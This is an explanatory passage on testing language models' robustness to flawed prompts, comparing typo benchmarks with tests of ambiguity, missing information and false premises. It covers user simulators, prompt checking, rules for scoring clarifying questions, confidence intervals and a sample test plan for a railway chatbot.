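Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and no ties, the formula is:

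ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here, ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.6.

With only five models, a correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance, even though it looks fairly strong. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 21 give a correlation of 0.6 or more. Unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, 35% of the time. With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant at the usual 5% level. The tester would need about 12 models for a correlation of 0.6 to be significant.

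The data also don't justify concluding that the two scores are unrelated. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to above 0.9, so the typo score could be an excellent guide to robustness against ambiguity or a misleading one. Even if the correlation were exactly 0.6, a buyer who picked model A for its typo score would get the third-best model on ambiguity.

### Several flaws tested on the same models

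In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on six multiple-choice tests with four groups of prompt changes. *Word-level* changes include typos, odd spacing and deleted function words. *Padding* puts characters such as quotation marks around the prompt. *Added context* includes personas and emotional phrases. *Paraphrases* were written by GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

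| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

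The rank correlation between the word-level drops and the others is 0.38 for paraphrase, 0.29 for padding and 0.14 for added context, calculated from the unrounded figures. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant, and none of these comes close. All three are positive, as one would expect if the scores had something in common, but they are too weak to be a good guide for choosing a model. GPT-5 had the smallest drop of the eight models under padding and the largest under paraphrase.

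Every change in Brittlebench is meant to keep the right answer the same. An LLM judge found that 99.8% of a sample of the riskiest word-level changes did so. The correlations therefore cover only changes in wording, and they don't show whether a typo score predicts how a model handles an ambiguous or incomplete request.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on versions of the same questions that contained typos or were meant to be ambiguous. Typos lowered scores a lot when the models answered from memory, but the models mostly recovered when they also received documents containing the answer. Ambiguity lowered scores in both settings. A developer who tested this kind of system only with typos would wrongly conclude that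 the documents had made it robust to flawed prompts.

The "ambiguous" questions don't test real ambiguity well, though. GPT-4o wrote them by adding words such as "might" or replacing specific terms with general ones. For example, it changed "when does the cannes film festival take place" to "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?", and most readers would give the same answer to both.

The same experiments show a clearer reversal among the search programs that find documents for the models. Programs that match exact words coped better with typos, while programs that compare meanings coped better with questions full of unnecessary detail. Ranking the programs on typos would therefore have favoured the wrong kind for users who write wordy questions. These programs are not language models, but many chatbots depend on a search program.

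The most recent comparison, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), covers agents. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with information that was missing, irrelevant or wrong. It made each change in four places: the user's message, the written procedures, the earlier context and the descriptions of the agent's tools. This gave 12 kinds of flaw, none of them typos. When the user's message lacked something essential, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

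Correlations between the 12 kinds of flaw were moderate, and stronger between flaws in the same place than between flaws of the same type. The calculation controlled for which model was being tested, so the correlations show whether two flaws tend to break the same tasks. They don't show whether the same models resist both flaws, so they don't bear directly on the third premise.

Xu and colleagues' overall results give a different reason for caution. They include each model's relative drop in score on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, and on Toolathlon, which involves work across several software applications. The rank correlation between the two sets of drops is only 0.05. Part of this is noise, because each benchmark had just 25 tasks and the lowest clean score on Toolathlon was 12%, or three tasks. Still, if models can rank so differently on two kinds of work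 with the same 12 flaws, a typo score from a maths test may not reliably predict robustness even to typos in other kinds of work.

The earlier comparison of AAVE with typos points the same way, though it covered only three models.

Nobody seems to have tested typos and content flaws together on enough models to settle the question of ranking. The strong form of the third premise, that typo scores don't predict robustness to other flaws, is plausible but unproven. The argument needs only the weaker form, that nobody has shown that they do. People who report a typo score as "robustness" are claiming that it generalises, so they need to provide the evidence.

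### Why the scores could come apart

A typo usually leaves plenty of evidence of the intended word. In "Which trian from York shoud I take to reach Leeds", the letters, the grammar and the two cities all point to "train". If the user leaves out "from York", nothing else in the sentence indicates York, so being better at reading misspelled words doesn't help a model work out where the trip starts.

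Putting a spelling corrector in front of a model could remove most of the effect of typos, which would greatly improve the system's typo score without improving how it handles content flaws. The corrector would leave "Which train should I take to reach Leeds by 9 a.m. this Friday?" unchanged, because every word is spelled correctly. It would also leave in the non-existent sleeper train and the request to "name one train only, and list three".

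A corrector cannot even fix all typing errors. One it cannot fix is the 2018 typed for 2019 in the earlier example. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) includes a prompt with instructions to correct misspelled words but generally leave wrong numbers alone.

Evidence about the intended word can also come from outside the question, which may be why the models in Perçin and colleagues' study recovered from typos once they had the right documents. But this doesn't explain their result on ambiguity, because a document that contains only the right answer should settle an ambiguous question too. Perhaps "might" led the models to hedge, or the vaguer wording made the relevant passage harder to find. The scores for typos and ambiguity did differ, but not clearly for the reason given here.

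The contrast between typos and omissions is also a matter of degree. A reader can restore some deleted words, as with "quality of life", and enough typos can make "York" unreadable. A very harsh typo test therefore removes some information, so its scores might correlate more closely with those of a missing-information test.

Flaws also differ in how visible they are. A non-word is a sign of an error, but an incomplete question or a false premise can read perfectly well. In a small analysis by Xu and colleagues of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, removing a tool from the agent's list lowered its success rate by about 5 points, while keeping the tool but giving it a false description lowered it by 21. The false description caused no error message, so nothing indicated to the agent that it was wrong. There were only 19 cases of each change, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

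The researchers also read 30 runs in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed because of a flaw it had been given. In 27 of them, the agent never flagged a possible problem. The sample included only failed runs, so it doesn't give a rate for all runs, but it suggests that the agent often failed because it didn't notice the flaw. A typo test hardly measures whether a model notices flaws, because a model can answer a misspelled question correctly without commenting on the spelling.

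A model should also carry on when a prompt contains a typo but ask when information is missing. Kumar and Mishra describe robustness as a collection of related capabilities and warn that improving one may harm another. Training a model to give the same answer however the prompt was damaged might raise its typo score and make it less likely to ask about York, though this is a possibility rather than a finding.

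Similar drops in score may have different causes. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares six kinds of text corruption in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, points out that two kinds can change a model's output to a similar degree while disrupting different parts of the model. A fix for one might do nothing for the other.

### Does general capability raise every score?

The main objection to the third premise is that better models may be better at everything. A typo score would then predict the scores for other flaws, because they would all reflect the same underlying ability.

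Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, make the strongest case that a typo score predicts robustness to other flaws. They ran nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the phrasing, the number of worked examples, random added characters and *temperature*, which controls how random the output is. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. They conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, that different perturbations are "largely equivalent", and that researchers may not need to measure robustness so much.

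If this is right, it also weakens the case for typo tests, because a tester could predict robustness from the clean score without adding any typos.

But the 92.4% mostly reflects differences between tasks. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on film reviews to 45% on graduate-level science questions, and models were more consistent on the easier tasks. The relationship between accuracy and consistency was weaker across models on a single task, which is the comparison someone choosing a model needs. On a set of yes/no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

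The claim that perturbations are equivalent is based on the finding that each had little effect on average accuracy. But two changes can both have small average effects while disrupting different models. Also, none of the 24 versions included misspelled words.

Consistency is the wrong goal for content flaws, as the train question without "from York" showed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to prompt changes that alter the meaning.

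Xu and colleagues' results give the objection some support on content flaws. On average, the three most capable of their ten models lost less than half as much as the other seven. But the overall relationship between capability and robustness wasn't statistically significant, and there were large exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general index of capability, but their relative drops on APEX-Agents were 4.4% and 46.6%.

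More reasoning doesn't remove the problem either. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its accuracy improved, but its average drop under three of the most harmful word-level changes only shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Greater capability probably raises most robustness scores together, but the evidence so far suggests that the scores still vary a lot between models of similar ability, which are the ones a buyer is likely to compare.

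### Where spelling did more harm

A second objection is that typo tests may already cover the flaw that matters most. In Brittlebench, word-level changes reduced all eight models' performance more than paraphrasing did, in most cases many times more. In the study of translation prompts, phonetic misspellings also had a more consistent effect than awkward phrasing. In a review of earlier work, *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that advanced models such as GPT-4 somewhat tolerate grammar and punctuation errors, though severely broken grammar still causes trouble.

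Other tests found the reverse. PromptRobust's word replacements did more damage than its typos, and in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), paraphrasing the questions hurt Llama 3 70B's performance more than superficial changes did on all three datasets. The effect was largest on a dataset whose paraphrases people had written to be as varied as possible. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write theirs, and note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

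The typo rate also affects this comparison. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make, whereas GPT-4o's paraphrases are usually fluent. A lower rate might have reversed the result.

So the harm misspellings do is a good reason to keep typos in a robustness test. But it doesn't weaken the third premise, because a flaw can be very harmful and still poorly predict how a model handles other flaws. These comparisons also cover only wording flaws, so they don't show that misspelling "York" is worse than leaving it out.

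### Results for the strongest models

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models. The three models that Perçin and colleagues tested have at most 8 billion parameters, and BlueBERT predates chatbots. Brittlebench includes two commercial models, but it ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. AgentPerturb tests the most recent models but doesn't include typos. The relationship between typo scores and robustness to content flaws is therefore unknown for the strongest models of late 2026, and it could be stronger or weaker than the older results suggest.

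Even the strongest models probably don't yet handle nearly all wording and content flaws well when they work as agents, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a relative drop of 12.6% on Toolathlon in Xu and colleagues' results. If they did, the gap left by typo tests might be small.

If models improved only on typos, the typo score would become less informative. Suppose five models have relative drops between 0.2% and 0.6% on typos. On a test of 1,000 questions, they would differ by only a few answers, and a second run could rank them differently. Such scores can't predict how the models handle missing information, even if typo scores predicted it well when the drops ranged from 5% to 30%.

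## Building and scoring a test that covers these flaws

A typo generator can add typos to a thousand prompts in seconds, and the existing answer key still applies. Testing other flaws takes more work because somebody has to write or find the prompts, check that each one has only the intended flaw, and decide what counts as a good response.

### Where flawed prompts can come from

| Source | Realism | Control over the flaw | Cost | Typical failure |
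|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Low for most flaws | High | Very low | The program changes the right answer and nobody notices |
| Rewriting by a language model | Medium | Medium | Low | The model adds, drops or tidies up details |
| Real logs | High | Low | Low to collect, high to label | Nobody knows what the user wanted |
| People recruited to write | Fairly high | Medium | High | The writers have all the facts in front of them |
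| User simulators | Medium at best | Fairly high | Low per conversation | The simulated user is too helpful |

Rules work well for typos but less well for anything that depends on meaning. A program can delete "from York", but it can't detect whether the user gave the starting point earlier in the conversation. Even rules based on a real dialect introduce errors, as Multi-VALUE's did.

A language model can make changes that no rule covers, as when FABLE's translator turned Chinese requests into weak English. It can also fail to add the intended flaw. For example, GPT-4o's "ambiguous" version of a question about the Cannes film festival was about as clear as the original.

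Logs contain the flaws that people produce in real prompts, but they rarely show what the user wanted, so there is no reference answer. A tester can take a flawed prompt from a log and have someone write a clean version. This works for misspellings and language learners' grammar mistakes, because a reader can tell what the user meant. It doesn't work when a user asks for train times without giving the departure station, because the person writing the clean version would have to invent one.

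A tester who recruits people to write prompts sets their goal and so knows the right answer. But someone who has just read "You want to travel from York" is less likely to forget to mention York than a real traveller is. Writers may also reuse the wording of their instructions, which the tester could reduce by describing the situation with a map or a diary page instead of sentences.

A sensible test generates typos with rules, collects dialect and learner English from people who speak them, and uses human-checked rewrites for content flaws. User simulators are mainly useful for testing what happens after the first message.

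### AgentNoiseBench's solvable noise

An automatic generator needs some way to avoid making tasks impossible. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, built one for agents that talk to users and call tools. Their "noise" includes both flaws in users' messages and faults in the tools' output. The method has three steps:

1. **Choose the types of noise.** The researchers studied logs of people using agents and picked problems that were common and costly. On the user's side, these were ambiguous instructions, inconsistent instructions, redundant information, changes of topic, and questions that probe the agent's limits.
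2. **Tune the generator.** A language model rewrites the messages. The researchers kept revising its instructions to find the version that most harmed a strong agent, such as OpenAI's o3, while leaving each task solvable.
3. **Freeze it.** They then used the same instructions to generate noise for every agent.

The second step searches for noise that lowers the model's performance, so the result is closer to PromptRobust's worst case than to average use, even though the types of noise come from logs.

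The solvability condition lets the benchmark keep its original success criteria. Wang and colleagues write it as a yes/no constraint, but they describe no human check that the altered tasks met it. Their published examples are also uneven. In the clean version of one example, a user asks exactly how many suitcases they can bring "with my reservation". The ambiguous version drops "exactly" and "with my reservation", which hardly matters if the agent can look up the booking. In the "inconsistent" version, the user thinks the limit is one or three suitcases, depending on the ticket, which is uncertainty rather than a contradiction.

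The benchmark's main result, an average accuracy loss of 20.8%, combines user noise with tool noise. The table shows a separate relative drop for each, calculated from the models' average scores.

| Tasks | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 11% | 34% |
| VitaBench (deliveries and other everyday services) | 19% | 23% |

A third group of tasks, searching for facts, had only tool noise, so the 20.8% figure doesn't measure the effect of flawed user messages alone. That effect is about 15% if the two benchmarks count equally.

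Wang and colleagues suggest that models can repair a flawed message from general knowledge but can't reconstruct what a failed tool should have returned. They also mention that user simulators are hard to control. A simulated user who still has the full task may supply the missing detail one turn later, which would make user noise look milder than it is.

The breakdown by type of flaw is less reliable. On retail tasks, ambiguity lowered every model's score more than contradictions did, although the paper's main text describes contradictions as the most harmful user noise and ambiguity as fairly harmless. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 74.1 to 56.2 with ambiguous instructions and to 60.0 with contradictory ones. On airline tasks, all 16 models had exactly the same scores under boundary probing as in the clean test, so the probing may never have reached the models. On delivery tasks,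 redundant information raised o3's score from 39.0 to 56.0.

### How simulated users differ from people

If a model asks clarifying questions during a test, someone has to answer them. Hiring people for every conversation is slow and expensive, so testers often tell an ordinary chatbot to play the user. But companies train chatbots to write clear, complete and polite text, and users often don't write like that.

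In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to play users. They took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM-8b learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. In one test, the assistant claimed not to know the answer to a question and asked the user for it. When playing the user, GPT-4o stayed in role 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b.

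The choice of simulator greatly affected the assistant's score. On 65 maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no real users took part in this comparison. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Some of the 17-point difference may therefore come from simulated users leaving out information the assistant needed.

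A direct comparison with people led to a different assessment of UserLM-8b. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

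The four models trained to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, all gave results below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated role instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. On their 100-point index of resemblance to people, UserLM-8b scored 62.0, GPT-4o 71.2 and the best simulator 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

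The two studies may disagree because they set different tasks. Simulating a user with a maths problem takes less role-playing than simulating a customer who has order numbers and conditions to remember. The index also includes the simulator's ratings of the agent afterwards, which UserLM-8b wasn't trained to give.

In tests of missing information, the worst problem with user simulators is that they volunteer everything, which removes the flaw the tester wants to study. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a simulated customer opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one asks for help with a return and gives only a first name. One solution is to write the flawed first message in advance and use the simulator only for replies, based on a short list of facts, much as Dutta and colleagues did.

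Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably work. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues used a prompt based on their own findings to do this. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Results also depend on which simulator the tester picks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated user. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that upgraded its simulator between two tests could mistake the higher score for progress in its agent.

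Seshadri and colleagues then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six success rates with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of standard American English, close to the simulated average, and 39.4% of the time with speakers of AAVE, about 11 points below it.

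Their finding that simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks is less certain, because the hardest tasks were those that had failed in all five simulated runs, and some would probably have succeeded on a sixth. This problem can't explain the difference between the two dialect groups, because both did the same tasks.

Simulated users can also mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for 49% of 45 failed conversations with simulated users, but for only 24% of 45 failed conversations with people, where they blamed the user for 62%. An agent that is good at catching users' mistakes would gain little from that skill in a test where simulated users make fewer of them.

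Even successful runs need checking, because the simulated user may not have followed its own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests for this and found a breach in nearly a quarter of the successful conversations. If a simulated traveller is instructed to say "York" but says "Leeds", the score is a poor measure of how well the agent did.

Simulators can still be useful for ranking models, since a simulator can overrate every model and still put them in the right order. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, that found a strong rank correlation with human judgments in maths tutoring and document writing. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds.

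### Checking the prompts

People need to confirm that a prompt with a wording flaw still has its original meaning. Each checker should see only the flawed prompt and either answer it or restate it, because someone who has just read the clean version will find the flawed one easier to understand. Checkers of a dialect prompt need to speak the dialect.

For a content flaw, a checker needs to confirm that the flaw is there. Without being told which flaw to expect, the checker lists the possible readings, names the missing detail or identifies the false claim. If a detail is missing, the checker also says whether an assistant could safely choose one. This affects the scoring, because an assistant can safely choose the tone of a birthday message but not a departure station.

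Skipping these checks can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that 15 of 500 misspelled prompts have become different questions, like the one in which 2019 turned into 2018. A model that correctly answers every question as written would lose three percentage points. Reviewers found error rates above 3% in both the rewritten coding problems and the Cancer-Myth questions.

The clean prompts need checking too, because some benchmark questions are underspecified before anyone alters them. If checkers disagree about what a clean prompt means, the tester should rewrite or remove it. If a prompt is meant to be ambiguous, disagreement is evidence that it has the intended flaw, and removing such prompts would leave only the easy cases.

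### Clean paraphrases as a control

Scores can also move when a prompt changes without getting worse. In *E-Bench*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2024) rewrote instructions from a public test set in several ways and checked by hand that every rewrite kept the original meaning. GPT-4 then judged whether each of six models gave better responses than an older reference model. The table shows the average win rates.

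| Change | Original | Rewritten | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 81.9% | 77.1% | 4.8 |
| Shortened | 80.8% | 76.7% | 4.1 |
| Made more colloquial | 81.5% | 75.0% | 6.5 |

The 6.5-point loss may not be entirely due to informal language, since ordinary paraphrasing, shown in the first row, led to a loss of 4.8 points. Subtracting 4.8 from 6.5 doesn't isolate the effect of informality, though, because each row uses different instructions. Zhang and colleagues made the shortest instructions colloquial and paraphrased those of medium length. A proper control would paraphrase the instructions that were made colloquial.

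The test also has to be run separately for each model. Paraphrasing lowered the smaller Llama 2 model's score by 9.0 points and GPT-4's by only 1.2. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Llama models may have overfitted to the original test set, in which case any new wording would remove the advantage they had on it. They also found that the smaller model sometimes asked for more information after a rewrite, and their test counted those responses as losses.

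The tester should therefore write several clean paraphrases of each request and compare the flawed version with their average:

effect of the flaw = average score on clean paraphrases − score on flawed prompts

Suppose a model scores 80 on the original prompts, 78, 77 and 76 on three sets of paraphrases, and 74 on the flawed prompts. The paraphrases average 77, so the flaw accounts for 3 points of the 6-point drop and rewording accounts for the other 3.

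The paraphrases should come from the same kind of writer as the flawed prompts. If a language model wrote the flawed versions, a language model should write the paraphrases, so that its style affects both. If AAVE speakers rewrote the problems freely, speakers of standard English should be free to do the same.

### Rules for scoring responses

| Prompt | Full marks | Loses marks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Gives the right answer | Gives a wrong answer, or asks a needless question |
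| Wording flaw | Gives the same answer as for the clean prompt | As for a clean prompt |
| Ambiguity | Asks which reading the user means, answers each one, or states its assumption | Picks a reading without saying so |
| Missing information | Asks for the detail, looks it up, or states a reasonable assumption | Invents the detail without saying so |
| False premise | Corrects the premise | Accepts the premise |
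| Contradiction | Points out the conflict, or follows one instruction and says which | Drops an instruction without saying so |

A clarifying question should earn marks only if it addresses the flaw in the prompt. If a request for a train leaves out the starting point, asking "First or standard class?" doesn't help. After a useful question, the tester sends a prepared reply ("York") and grades the final answer too, because otherwise a model could get full marks for asking and then name the wrong train.

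A model also has to state its assumption in time for the user to correct it. Mentioning the assumption is much less useful if an agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

The test penalizes needless clarifying questions so that a model can't score well by always asking them. It also pairs each question that has a false premise with a similar one that has a true premise, so that a model can't score well by always objecting.

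An LLM judge can apply these rules, but it needs narrow questions, such as "Does the response ask where the journey starts?" Broad ratings are riskier. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as the people in Zhou and colleagues' study, it rated the agent higher than they did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality.

Fixed automatic checks have problems too. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. These people may have been wrong, because a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. A tester should have experts read a sample of these disagreements before deciding which score to trust.

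### When a question is worth asking

Whether a question is needless depends on how likely the model is to guess correctly and how much a mistake would cost. If asking always settles the matter, the comparison is simple:

cost of guessing = (1 − chance of guessing right) × cost of an error

Suppose that the test deducts 10 points for an error and 2 for a clarifying question. If the model has a 70% chance of guessing right, guessing loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average, so it should ask. At 90%, guessing loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average, so it should answer. The break-even point is 80%.

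Stating the assumption can reduce the penalty for a wrong guess. If the evening traveller notices "Assuming you mean 9 a.m." and asks again, the penalty might be 4 instead of 10. With a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is less than the penalty of 2 for asking. But if an agent is about to delete files and an error carries a penalty of 100, it should ask unless it is more than 98% sure.

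The people who check the prompts can help estimate the chance of guessing right. If seven out of ten read "by 9" as morning, the estimate is 70%. But with only ten people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The tester should use more checkers, or accept either a clarifying question or an answer when the estimate is near the break-even point.

Using the same costs for the whole test shows what happens to a model that always asks. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 prompts are clear and the other 300 leave a 70% chance of guessing right. If the model gets all the clear ones right, the totals are:

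- always asking: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000
- never asking: 300 × 3 = 900
- asking only on the 300 unclear prompts: 300 × 2 = 600

Always asking for clarification is the worst policy here, even though it prevents every error. The penalties are judgment calls, so the tester should choose them before seeing results, publish them, and show whether the ranking changes under other reasonable values.

### How certain a difference is

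A loss of three points may be due to chance. Suppose a tester runs a model on 500 requests, each written as a clean paraphrase and as a misspelled version. On the misspelled versions, the model loses 28 correct answers and gains 13. The outcome changes on 41 requests, or about 8%, and the net loss is 15 answers, or 3 points.

Because each flawed prompt has a clean partner, the uncertainty depends mainly on how many outcomes changed:

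standard error = √((share changed − net loss²) ÷ number of pairs)

Here, the standard error is √((0.082 − 0.03²) ÷ 500) = 0.0127, or 1.27 points. The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.27, or about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The typos probably did some harm, but it could be anywhere from negligible to nearly twice the measured amount.

If the tester had used different requests for the clean and misspelled sets and scored 80% and 77%, the interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 8 percentage points. Using the same requests in both sets halves the interval's width because the difficulty of the requests cancels out.

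The numbers of lost and gained answers belong in the report too. If the model had lost 65 answers and gained 50, the net loss would still be 3 points, but the interval would include zero. Such a model would also be much less predictable for users.

Adding prompts narrows the interval slowly. If about 8% of outcomes change, getting a margin of one percentage point either way takes roughly 3,000 pairs. Ten misspelled versions of the same request don't count as ten pairs, because they share the same difficulty. The tester should average the results for each request, then calculate the interval across requests. Repeated runs should be averaged in the same way, and they are still worth doing because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt.

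### A sample test plan

The following plan is for a company that wants to compare two models for a railway chatbot.

1. **Collect requests.** Draw 500 requests from the company's own logs, with users' permission. Write a clean version of each, inventing a journey where the original left one out, and settle the right answer.
2. **Write the controls.** Make three clean paraphrases of every request.
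3. **Add wording flaws.** Use a program for typos and publish its settings. Have learners of English and speakers of each relevant dialect write their own versions.
4. **Add content flaws.** Make separate sets with an ambiguity, a missing detail, a false premise and a contradiction. Not every request can carry every flaw, so write extra requests where a set is too small. Pair each false premise with a true one.
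5. **Check the prompts.** Have at least three people check each version without seeing the original, with more for ambiguous prompts. Report how many they rejected.
6. **Run the models.** Allow free-form responses and run each prompt several times. Answer clarifying questions from a fixed list of facts.
7. **Grade the responses.** Use an LLM judge with narrow questions, and have people grade a random sample from every set.
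8. **Repeat some conversations with people.** Include easy and hard requests and several groups of users. Check whether the better model is still better.
9. **Report each flaw separately.** Give the effect, its interval, and the numbers of answers gained and lost. Only then calculate a total.

We can add errors and questions into one total by using the penalties from the previous calculation, 10 for an error and 2 for a question. The table shows invented results. Model B asks more questions, including some unnecessary ones. The last two columns are two guesses at how often each kind of prompt occurs.

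| Prompt | Average cost, model A | Average cost, model B | Share, guess 1 | Share, guess 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 0.9 | 60% | 40% |
| Typos | 0.6 | 1.0 | 15% | 15% |
| Second-language grammar | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Dialect | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Ambiguity | 2.6 | 2.0 | 5% | 10% |
| Missing detail | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5% | 20% |
| False premise | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4% | 4% |
| Contradiction | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1% | 1% |

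Each model's total is the sum of its costs, each multiplied by its share. Under the first guess, the total per prompt is 0.95 for model A and 1.15 for model B, so A is better. Under the second, it is 1.46 for A and 1.40 for B, so B is slightly better.

There are no reliable counts of most flaws to check such guesses against, so the company should label a sample of its own logs and publish the shares it used. This simple total also doesn't account for prompts with two flaws at once, such as a typo and a missing station. Another company whose users mostly write in a second language can apply its own shares to the separate rows and may choose the other model.
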